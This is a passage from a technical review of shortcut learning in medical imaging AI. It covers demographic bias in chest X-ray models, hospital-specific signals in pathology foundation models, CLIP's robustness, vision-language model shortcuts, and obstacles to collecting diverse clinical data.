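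If $\varepsilon$ is small, the network represents patients with the same diagnosis similarly, whichever group they belong to. Alloula and colleagues proved that, in this case, retraining the last layer on a different mix of groups cannot change one group's accuracy much without changing everyone's. A developer could measure this separation between groups before paying to recruit more patients. The proof doesn't cover retraining the whole network, and the evidence that separation makes accuracy sensitive to the training mix is still preliminary.

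### Demographic information in 3,456 models

Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can recognise race in medical images, but did not establish whether diagnostic models use such information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using six public chest X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, each with between 6,354 and 357,167 images. They ran further checks on skin and eye images.

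Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, to detect an enlarged heart, pleural effusion or pneumothorax, or to recognise an X-ray with no abnormality. The networks differed in training method, settings and random seed. To measure how much demographic information each network contained, they froze its internal features and trained a logistic regression on them to predict the patient's age group, sex, race, or sex and race together.

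The study measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. This rate is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as negative for the three conditions, or as healthy for "no finding". The gaps between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 reached 30 percentage points. Networks with more demographic information tended to have larger gaps.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation between demographic information and the gap |
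|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are consistent with a shortcut but don't prove one, because a change in training settings could affect both quantities. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing gives stronger evidence because they deliberately varied how much demographic information a model encoded.

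Another approach is to vary the link between group and disease. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, using brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They confirmed that networks could recognise sex and race in the scans, then trained diagnostic networks on data in which Alzheimer's was more common in one group and tested them on data in which it was more common in the other. Performance dropped markedly when the link involved sex, especially for people with Alzheimer's. The drop was smaller for race, but the link was also weaker, because one of the main datasets had only 85 Black participants.

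Achara and colleagues also compared the brain regions that mattered for recognising sex with those that became more important in the biased diagnostic networks. The two rankings correlated at 0.59 to 0.85. But they had subtracted the same baseline ranking from both, which alone can produce a correlation of about 0.5 between unrelated rankings. A permutation test that allowed for this was significant in both types of network for only one of the two sex-biased datasets. The drop in performance is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the brain maps.

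### Corrected models at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to remove demographic shortcuts. Some methods gave more weight to neglected groups, and others used adversarial training, in which one part of the network is trained to identify the patient's group while the rest is trained to produce features that prevent it. On held-out MIMIC-CXR images, standard networks missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. The corrected networks closed that gap with a similar AUROC.

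For the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A hospital that applied the correction might therefore equalise one kind of error while making the predicted risks less reliable for some patients.

The researchers then tested the networks on the other five collections. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC on the new data, but a smaller fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR was a much less reliable sign of a smaller gap on the new data. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three others.

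A network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no abnormality had almost the same error rate for women and men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women but only 0.8 among men. Balancing CheXpert more carefully would not have revealed this, because the gap came from how the change of hospital affected each sex.

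Choosing the network with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR was therefore a poor strategy. Networks whose features contained the least demographic information had smaller gaps on new data, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Among training methods, adversarial training did best. The reported p-values, some below $10^{-90}$, exaggerate how certain these findings are, because they come from comparing a thousand resamplings of the same 42 results.

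### One threshold for everyone

A model may miss disease more often in one group because it recognises the disease less well in that group, or because it gives everyone in the group lower scores, so that fewer patients cross a shared threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared these two explanations for 117 chest X-ray models, built by training simple classifiers on features from nine existing networks.

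Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC, but some had one in false positives. In MIMIC-CXR, 107 models had a significant difference in false positives, and the typical gap was 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. In CheXpert, 54 models did, with a typical gap of 6.

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients without the finding and 28% of those from White patients without it. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from White patients. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, both groups' figures imply an AUROC of about 0.78, so the groups would differ only in where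 the threshold falls relative to their scores.

Shortcuts could still explain this pattern. Suppose a model recognises a patient's group and adjusts the odds of disease for that group's prevalence, as in Kina and Petersen's account of chest drains. Everyone in the group gets the same adjustment, so their ranking and the AUROC within the group stay the same, but more or fewer of them cross the threshold. This prevalence shortcut would produce what Lotfinia and colleagues found. So would a real difference between the groups, for example if one group more often had other conditions that look similar on an X-ray.

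The results are evidence against the idea that the model saw too few of a group's images to learn to read them, since that should lower the AUROC. Pretraining on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category did not remove the gap in false alarms, and a network with random, untrained weights had a gap of about the same size. But every final classifier was trained on the ordinary, unbalanced data, so the experiment doesn't show what balancing all the training data would do.

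The AUROC tests in MIMIC-CXR could have missed race differences large enough to matter, because a difference had to exceed roughly 0.08 to count as significant and the typical observed difference was 0.06. Age was an exception to the AUROC finding, since even within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others.

Pooling patients from different hospitals can make a model's performance appear to differ by race. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the test patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients and three-quarters of the Black patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals.

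Lotfinia and colleagues advise hospitals to examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. They did not test separate thresholds, and using them would require knowing each patient's group, which many datasets don't record.

### Should a model ignore age, sex and race?

Adversarial training aims to remove demographic information from a model's features. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that this is often the wrong goal. If the features have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A perfect model would flag 30% and 10%, so its features could not have the same distribution in both groups. A model that flags the same share of both groups must make mistakes, and the two groups' error rates must add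 up to at least 20 percentage points.

A weaker requirement is that the features look the same across groups, but only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows the disease to be more common in one group than another and gives equal error rates, but except in special cases the model cannot also be calibrated within each group. The requirement is a problem when the disease tends to be more severe in one group, because the model has to represent that group's severe cases the same way as another group's mild ones. Petersen and colleagues point out that error rates can be equal even when this requirement is not met.

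One could instead require that a prediction stay the same if only the patient's sex changed. This is hard to define for an X-ray because sex affects the image in many ways, some of which matter for diagnosis.

The main contrary evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that models with less demographic information had smaller gaps at new hospitals. They too accept that a model should sometimes use a patient's group. For instance, sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, whereas race may be linked to a disease through social conditions that vary between places and over time.

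Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the link between group and disease will be the same at the hospital that uses the model. Ignoring the group discards medical information if the link stays the same, but using the group creates a shortcut if the link changes. Knopp and colleagues suggest studying models that receive a patient's sex as an explicit input, which would make its influence easier to inspect than if the model inferred sex from the scan.

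### Models built for one population

*The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some populations need their own models, which challenges the assumption behind broad recruitment that a single model can serve every group in its training data. Its example is former gold miners in southern Africa, many of whom have tuberculosis, silicosis or both. Silicosis is scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust, and on an X-ray it can hide or mimic tuberculosis. Telling the two diseases apart affects both treatment and compensation.

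Imported systems are less accurate at distinguishing tuberculosis from silicosis. In tests published in 2020, the best commercial system had an AUROC above 0.98 for distinguishing diseased lungs from normal ones, but 0.81 for identifying tuberculosis among cases of tuberculosis, silicosis or both.

Terespolsky and colleagues used a public model trained on international data to examine about 2,000 X-rays from miners. They plotted the X-rays so that images with similar features inside the model appeared close together. International patients with and without tuberculosis formed separate clusters, but miners with and without the disease were mixed in a single cluster. Miners without tuberculosis appeared closer to international patients who had it than to those who did not.

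The researchers also found that halving the image resolution cut the accuracy of silicosis detection by up to 5% but did not harm tuberculosis detection. A developer who tuned a system for tuberculosis alone could therefore choose a resolution that makes silicosis harder to detect.

This is good evidence that the miners' X-rays differ from those in public datasets, but weaker evidence for training models only on local data. The plot does not measure diagnostic accuracy. Most of the miners' tuberculosis was inactive, so differences in the disease may explain part of the separation. Terespolsky and colleagues also don't report a locally built model that outperforms an international one adapted with local images. They argue that adaptation works poorly when local data are scarce and that it can preserve the original model's biases, but scarce data would also limit a model trained from scratch.

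The intensive-care studies support part of their case, because models trained on local patients usually beat models trained on pooled data from elsewhere. Outside data can still be useful because, as Rolf and colleagues' formula suggests, some of what a model learns applies to every group. For the miners, a model could learn general features of lungs from outside X-rays, but hardly any public datasets include silicosis cases, so it would need local data to learn to distinguish the disease from tuberculosis.

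Companies have little reason to build a system for silicosis because it is rare in most wealthy countries, and Terespolsky and colleagues argue that public teams would be freer to publish their failures. These reasons for public development do not depend on accuracy, but public teams would still have to check for shortcuts. In one comparison of three models on international X-rays, the most accurate model, at 95%, focused on a letter "J" in the corner of an example image, while a model with 80% accuracy focused on the nodule. Such markers appear on X-rays everywhere, including those from a single local hospital.

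## Do models trained on very large and varied datasets still use shortcuts?

Most of the medical models described so far learned from one dataset or a handful. Developers increasingly start with a foundation model, which is pretrained on a very large collection of images, and adapt it to a task with a smaller dataset. Pretraining might reduce reliance on shortcuts in two ways. The model can already recognise many features, so the core feature may no longer be much harder to learn than a spurious one. It has also been trained on kinds of image that the smaller dataset lacks. In experiments, pretraining mostly brings the second benefit. Foundation models perform better on unfamiliar images, but they still pick up spurious features, and adapting one to biased data can still teach it a shortcut.

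### What pretraining can change

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, worked out what pretraining can change in logistic regression. Adaptation starts from the pretrained weights $w_{\text{init}}$. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs contain. If the inputs span a subspace $W$ and the loss has a minimum, the final weights are

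$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the adaptation data. The second term is the part of the pretrained weights that lies in directions missing from those data.

Suppose a developer adapts a pretrained model to photographs of cows and camels, all taken in daytime, in which 90% of the cows stand on grass. The photographs contain no information about darkness, so the model keeps what it learned about night-time pictures in pretraining. But they do show grass, and they alone determine how much weight the model gives it, so the model would end up relying on grass as much as one trained from scratch.

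Neural networks do not follow this formula exactly, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also altered ImageNet photographs to see whether the same pattern held. In one test, a colour tint that had matched the label in training no longer did. In another, some classes became more common and others rarer. Neither test introduced anything unfamiliar, and pretrained networks did hardly any better on them than networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary images. The pretrained networks did much better than the others in two further tests, one with tints absent from training and one with upside-down images.

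The robot policy π0 and Kina and Petersen's medical foundation models both used shortcuts after being adapted to biased data, despite their pretraining.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, and its results seemed to show that pretraining could do more. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell by only 6 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original test set, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

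Researchers measure this advantage as effective robustness, which uses the line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. If $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP was more robust in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test whether captions mattered, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Training on this text gave about the same effective robustness as training on the usual labels. They also turned the captions of 15 million Flickr pictures into labels by simple word matching. A model trained on these labels performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method. Earlier research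 had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but barely changes effective robustness, which ruled out dataset size as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was CLIP's more diverse training data.

But combining sources does not necessarily help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six collections of captioned pictures from the web. Pictures from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the most robustness to objects in unusual positions. When the researchers mixed 7.5 million pictures from Flickr with 7.5 million from the wider web, the model's robustness was between that of models trained on each source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million pictures. Similarly, in the hospital studies, pooling data tended to beat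 a poorly chosen source but not a well-chosen one.

Later researchers investigated what kind of diversity had helped CLIP. CLIP might have done well only because its training data contained copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed close matches to those images, and CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) point out that this left at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and similar renditions in the training data. They trained new CLIP models on sets of 57 million images with different contents.

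| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings came from having seen drawings in training.

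The later work therefore supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the data mattered most, but explains it more narrowly, attributing the benefit of web data on seemingly new kinds of images largely to the data already including such images. A hospital cannot count on the same benefit if the web lacks images like those from its scanner or patients.

### The hospital in the tissue sample

Pathology provides a more direct test because researchers know one of the main spurious features and have measured it in many foundation models. To diagnose cancer, pathologists examine thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and often scanned. The colours and fine detail of the resulting image depend partly on the laboratory's methods and scanner. A pathology foundation model turns each small patch of a scanned slide into an embedding, and developers train a simple classifier on the embeddings.

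*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains that pretraining rewards a model for capturing any pattern that recurs in the images. Laboratories leave such patterns. Pretraining usually involves no diagnoses, so it can't directly teach the model that a certain stain means cancer. But if cancer is more common at one hospital than at another, the classifier can use the laboratories' patterns as a shortcut, as the chest X-ray models did.

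de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

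with both counts added up over all the patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Even that is a low bar, because random embeddings would score about 1 on these data. All ten models strongly encoded the centre. From the embeddings of one of them, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

To see whether this information affected diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which had patches from all five centres, they checked where the neighbours with the wrong label came from when the classifier made a mistake. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

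### Scores for 20 models

The original index counts neighbours that match both the cancer type and the centre, although these do not show which of the two mattered. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark with a newer version that leaves them out:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbours from another centre with the same biological class, and $OS$ is the number from the same centre with another class. Suppose that, of a patch's ten neighbours, four match both its class and its centre, three match only the class, two match only the centre and one matches neither. The original index is 7/6, or about 1.17, and the newer one is 3/5, or 0.6. The newer index runs from 0 to 1, so scores on the two scales are not comparable.

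Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on images from 34 centres and found weaknesses in every model. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that these models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to rise with the amount of training data (correlation 0.692). With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.36 to 0.87. The models also differed in design and training method, so the extra data may not explain the whole trend.

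The trend also does not show that variety of source was responsible. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models. Virchow2 had the largest training dataset of the eight, with 3.1 million slides, but 85% of those slides came from one institution.

Another comparison, *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, concludes that diversity matters more than volume. It reports that performance at recognising tissue structure correlated with both the number of body sites in the pretraining data (0.74) and the number of patients (0.73). These correlations are too close to show whether diversity or volume matters more, and most of the study's other correlations were not statistically significant. Including more body sites also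 adds variety in content, which would not necessarily make a model less sensitive to which hospital an image came from.

An average index can hide weak spots. Grisi and colleagues found that on lymph-node images from breast cancer patients, only 10–46% of patches contributed to the newer index, depending on the model. The other patches had no neighbours of either relevant kind among their 11 nearest. The researchers therefore proposed a score for every patch:

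$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here $d_{SO}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches from other centres with the same class, and $d_{OS}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches from the same centre with a different class. A negative score means that the centre outweighs the biology for that patch. Virchow2's median score was 0.20, so for a typical patch $d_{OS}$ was 1.5 times $d_{SO}$, but 13% of its patches scored zero or less. Across the 20 models in this study, that share ranged from 9% to 99%.

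### Training models to ignore the stain

Several groups have tried to remove information about the laboratory from existing models by training them further. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before this training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node images clustered by medical centre, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered largely by whether it contained cancer rather than by centre, although none of the five centres had supplied images for the extra training. Filiot and colleagues released two of the improved models but not the training recipe. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also reduced traces of the original dataset, by training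 a small add-on with strong random changes to the images.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a fully public method. It uses a dataset of 46 types of human tissue, with 13 versions of the standard stain and seven scanners in every combination. During training, the model receives one patch and has to find the same spot in the tissue among 900 patches that all share a stain and scanner setting different from the first patch's. Because the setting is the same for all 900, the model has to use the tissue itself to find the match.

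SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and most ended up near 0.9. The table compares these results with the average AUROC on 38 whole-slide classification tasks.

| Model | Robustness index | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

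The researchers used the index to decide which version of each model to keep, so its rise somewhat overstates the improvement. They did not use the AUROC for this choice, and it still improved for every model, but by much less.

### Do better scores bring fewer diagnostic errors?

Tests with a deliberate shortcut give the clearest evidence that they might. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Classifiers built on models with a higher median score for biology over centre lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 at the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The newer robustness index predicted the losses at the training centres about as well. Kömen and colleagues found that using more robust models and correcting the embeddings considerably reduced diagnostic errors but did not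 eliminate them.

The relationship is weaker when nobody has planted a shortcut. Meseguer and colleagues tested eight models on 621 slides of six types of skin tumour from two Spanish hospitals. Models whose embeddings differed less between the hospitals tended to classify the tumours more accurately, but this difference accounted for only 35–43% of the variation in accuracy. With eight models, neither result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One model, PLIP, may have produced much of the trend, because it had the most hospital-dependent embeddings and by far the lowest accuracy with the better of the two classifiers.

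Ebbert and Della Corte found a case where the two measures gave conflicting results. They tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, using patches from nine biopsies at one hospital. Classifiers were trained on the models' embeddings of eight biopsies and then graded the ninth. Those using Virchow2, which had the highest robustness index in de Jong and colleagues' study, were only 47.2% accurate. Those using HistoEncoder, a smaller model trained on prostate tissue, were the most accurate at 59.7%, even though its embeddings made it easiest to tell which biopsy a patch came from. A model can evidently encode a spurious feature strongly and still be the most useful because it encodes the disease better. Nine biopsies are too few for a firm ranking, and because all came from one hospital, resistance to differences between hospitals could not have improved accuracy.

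Removing information about the laboratory can also worsen results. SPECTRA made calibration worse in four of the seven models. On one set of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The models may have stopped using a shortcut that works within the archive, or they may have lost real information about the disease. The SPECTRA paper says that its results do not distinguish between these explanations and that it did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

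### Umbrellas and sunshine

Vision-language models answer many kinds of written questions about pictures, and there is no fixed list of spurious features to check. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for shortcuts among the mistakes of one such model, GPT-4o. For example, a model might say that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

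SpuriVerse is a benchmark of 124 spurious correlations drawn from GPT-4o's errors on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrongly. The researchers prompted it to pick out the errors that a spurious feature could explain, which left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each one, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models.

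Comparing results with and without the feature gives stronger evidence than the original mistake, but a test with ten pictures is noisy. A model that was right half the time on both sets would show a gap of 30 points by chance about 13% of the time, and the probability that at least one of three such models would show it is about 35%. Since 64% of the questions passed, chance is unlikely to explain most of them, though it could explain some.

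Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original pictures. The models scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions. The scores were low partly because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, and other models often make the same mistakes. GPT-4o's score rose from 15.3% to 47.0% on the generated pictures with the spurious feature. The benchmark shows that these models had such weaknesses, but not how often the weaknesses affect ordinary use.

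The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on some of the correlations and tested it on others.

| Fine-tuning data | Original pictures, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with spurious features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

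The rise from 35.2% to 78.4% suggests that training on many different shortcuts can help a model resist new ones. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in performance on ordinary questions as a sign that models had relied on shortcuts to answer them. The model may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject the most obvious option, because every generated picture had a prominent feature that suggested a wrong answer. That rule would work on the unseen correlations but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned model on matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish these explanations.

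Developers have since replaced the models in this comparison, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores do not describe current systems. Newer models may no longer rely on many of these 124 correlations but may still rely on others. Finding those would require repeating the search on the newer models' errors.

Models that answer questions about medical scans may also use the text as a shortcut. For example, a question about an elderly smoker who has lost weight suggests lung cancer even without the scan. Researchers can check for this shortcut by withholding the image. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the text or from what the model already knows. Some of that accuracy reflects sound medical reasoning, since doctors use a patient's history too, so it is more useful to measure how much accuracy improves when the model receives the right scan.

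### Variety with and without a plan

Web collections and hospital archives contain whatever combinations of features people happened to record, so they can introduce a model to new kinds of image but often preserve the correlations between features. In SPECTRA's training data, by contrast, every tissue appears with every stain and scanner, so neither the stain nor the scanner predicts the tissue. The researchers adapted existing models using 50 of the 91 stain-scanner combinations and tested them on pairs of images from the other 41. When two images of the same tissue differed only in the scanner, the original models matched the right spot 75–98% of the time, and the adapted models did so more than 99% of the time. When the images differed only in the stain, adaptation raised the success rate from 56–83% to 88–93%.

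A planned dataset can also be small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour on just 64 pictures, chosen to remove the bias in the celebrity photographs described earlier. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole celebrity dataset, even though the 64 pictures were much less diverse. Their explanation is that pretraining helped the model cope with unfamiliar faces, while the small dataset taught it which feature to use. Similarly, in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, foundation models coped better with changes in stain and scanner when training included a few slides with varied stains.

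Planning what to vary in the training data works only for spurious links that someone has identified. SPECTRA's training images came from a single institution and varied only in stain and scanner, so a model could not learn from them to ignore differences in how surgeons remove tissue or in which patients a hospital treats.

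## What makes diverse clinical data hard to collect?

A laboratory can vary the stain or the scanner by processing the same tissue several times, but data from different kinds of patients has to come from the places that treat them. Before a scan can help train a model, the patient has to reach care, a doctor has to order the scan, and the hospital has to keep a usable digital record. The patient may then have to consent, the hospital has to share the record, and the record has to remain in the dataset after the raw files are cleaned.

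A group's share of the data can shrink at each of these six steps. If a group makes up 10% of the people with a disease, and its members are 80% as likely as everyone else to get through each step, they would make up only 2.8% of the final dataset.

### From patient to training set

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how data go missing early on. People who cannot afford to travel to hospital miss appointments, which leaves gaps in their records. Taking data from large city hospitals leaves out people in remote areas, and poorer health systems may lack the equipment or money to build datasets at all.

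Researchers have mostly measured the combined result of these losses rather than the loss at each step. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) covers 171 studies of medical models in clinical use, with 209,772 patients. Among the studies that reported a location, 62.2% of the patient cohorts came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. Almost half of the cohorts came from China and the United States, where the patients were mainly from wealthy regions or cities. Researchers tried finished models on these patients, so the training data may have had a different mix.

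Public datasets also come mostly from a few places. According to *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026), about 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe. Most of the scans come from GE, Siemens, Philips or Toshiba machines.

Coverage can be uneven within a rich country too. In 2020, Kaushal and colleagues found that 34 US states had supplied no patients to any of 56 deep-learning studies, according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. That paper tested a commercial tool on brain scans from 44 states for bleeding and from 40 for blocked arteries, which shows that wider coverage is possible. But the tool was already finished, so the test doesn't show where its training data came from.

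Doctors decide whom to scan, and a biased measurement can influence that decision. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high in people with darker skin. If a clinic ordered chest scans only for patients with a low reading, some patients with darker skin would not get a scan, even though they were as ill as others who got one.

Studies that recruit patients can exclude further groups through their entry rules. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by December 2025. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. Trials also often excluded people who did not speak English, especially in neurology, and none of the 34 analysed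 results by language.

Hospitals and companies keep most of their data to themselves. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 clinical AI studies and found that only 16% of the models used openly accessible data. Researchers without access to private records therefore reuse the same few collections, such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR for chest X-rays.

Cleaning a dataset can remove patients as well as errors. Alderman and colleagues note that curators sometimes delete patients whose recorded gender does not fit one of two categories. Another common rule is to drop every record with a missing value. Suppose a dataset has 20 fields, and each is missing at random for 5% of patients in a poorly served group and 2% of other patients. The rule keeps about 36% of the poorly served group's records and 67% of the other patients' records. If the poorly served group made up 10% of patients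 before cleaning, it would make up less than 6% afterwards.

*Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* identified 54 public datasets and found that they generally did not report skin type, so nobody can calculate how diverse most of them are. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites one assessment that found skin-type labels on only 2.1% of images. An exception is Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs from dermatology atlases that researchers later labelled by skin type. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* used 13,844 of its images showing skin types I to IV and 2,168, or 14% of the total, showing the two darkest types.

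### Making records from different hospitals match

Hospitals record the same fact in different ways, so a team that pools their data has to translate it into a common form, a process called harmonisation. Shared standards exist, such as OMOP for patient records and DICOM for medical images, but someone still has to map each hospital's codes and units onto them. For example, one hospital may record a kidney test result as 1.0 milligram per decilitre and another may record the same result as 88 micromoles per litre. If nobody converts the units, a model can infer from the size of the number which hospital the patient attended.

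Translation can also discard detail. If one hospital distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia and another records only "pneumonia", the pooled data can keep the distinction only for the first hospital's patients. Alderman and colleagues point out that countries also define racial and ethnic categories differently, and that caste or tribe matters more in some places. Teams often merge these categories into broader ones, which can hide a small group inside "other".

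Images from different hospitals are also hard to combine. One hospital may save CT scans in 1-millimetre slices and another in 5-millimetre slices. A team can average the thin slices to match the thick ones, but this blurs small abnormalities, and no calculation can restore the detail missing from the thick slices. Keeping both kinds preserves the detail, but a model could then use slice thickness to identify the hospital.

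Removing patients' identities takes several checks, because names can appear in the file's technical header, in the text of a radiologist's report or in the image itself, as they often do in ultrasound. A head scan may also contain enough detail to reconstruct the patient's face. The removal itself can reveal where an image came from. If one hospital blacks out the corner of every image and another does not, the black corner identifies the first hospital.

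Labels are harder to harmonise because they record judgements. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia. Suppose a hospital's reports mention definite pneumonia in 10% of patients and possible pneumonia in another 10%. The labelled prevalence is 20% if the team counts the possible cases and 10% if it doesn't. This choice can therefore create a difference in prevalence between hospitals that encourages a model to recognise the hospital.

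A label defined the same way everywhere can also mean different things for different patients. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients who needed care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Recruiting more Black patients would not have corrected this, because their labels would have had the same fault.

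### How many patients does a small group require?

Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients, and 5% of its members have a disease. Then only one patient in 1,000 is a group member with the disease, so a dataset needs about 100,000 patients to include 100 such cases.

Researchers need these cases to measure sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a model detects. If a model detects a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, a standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

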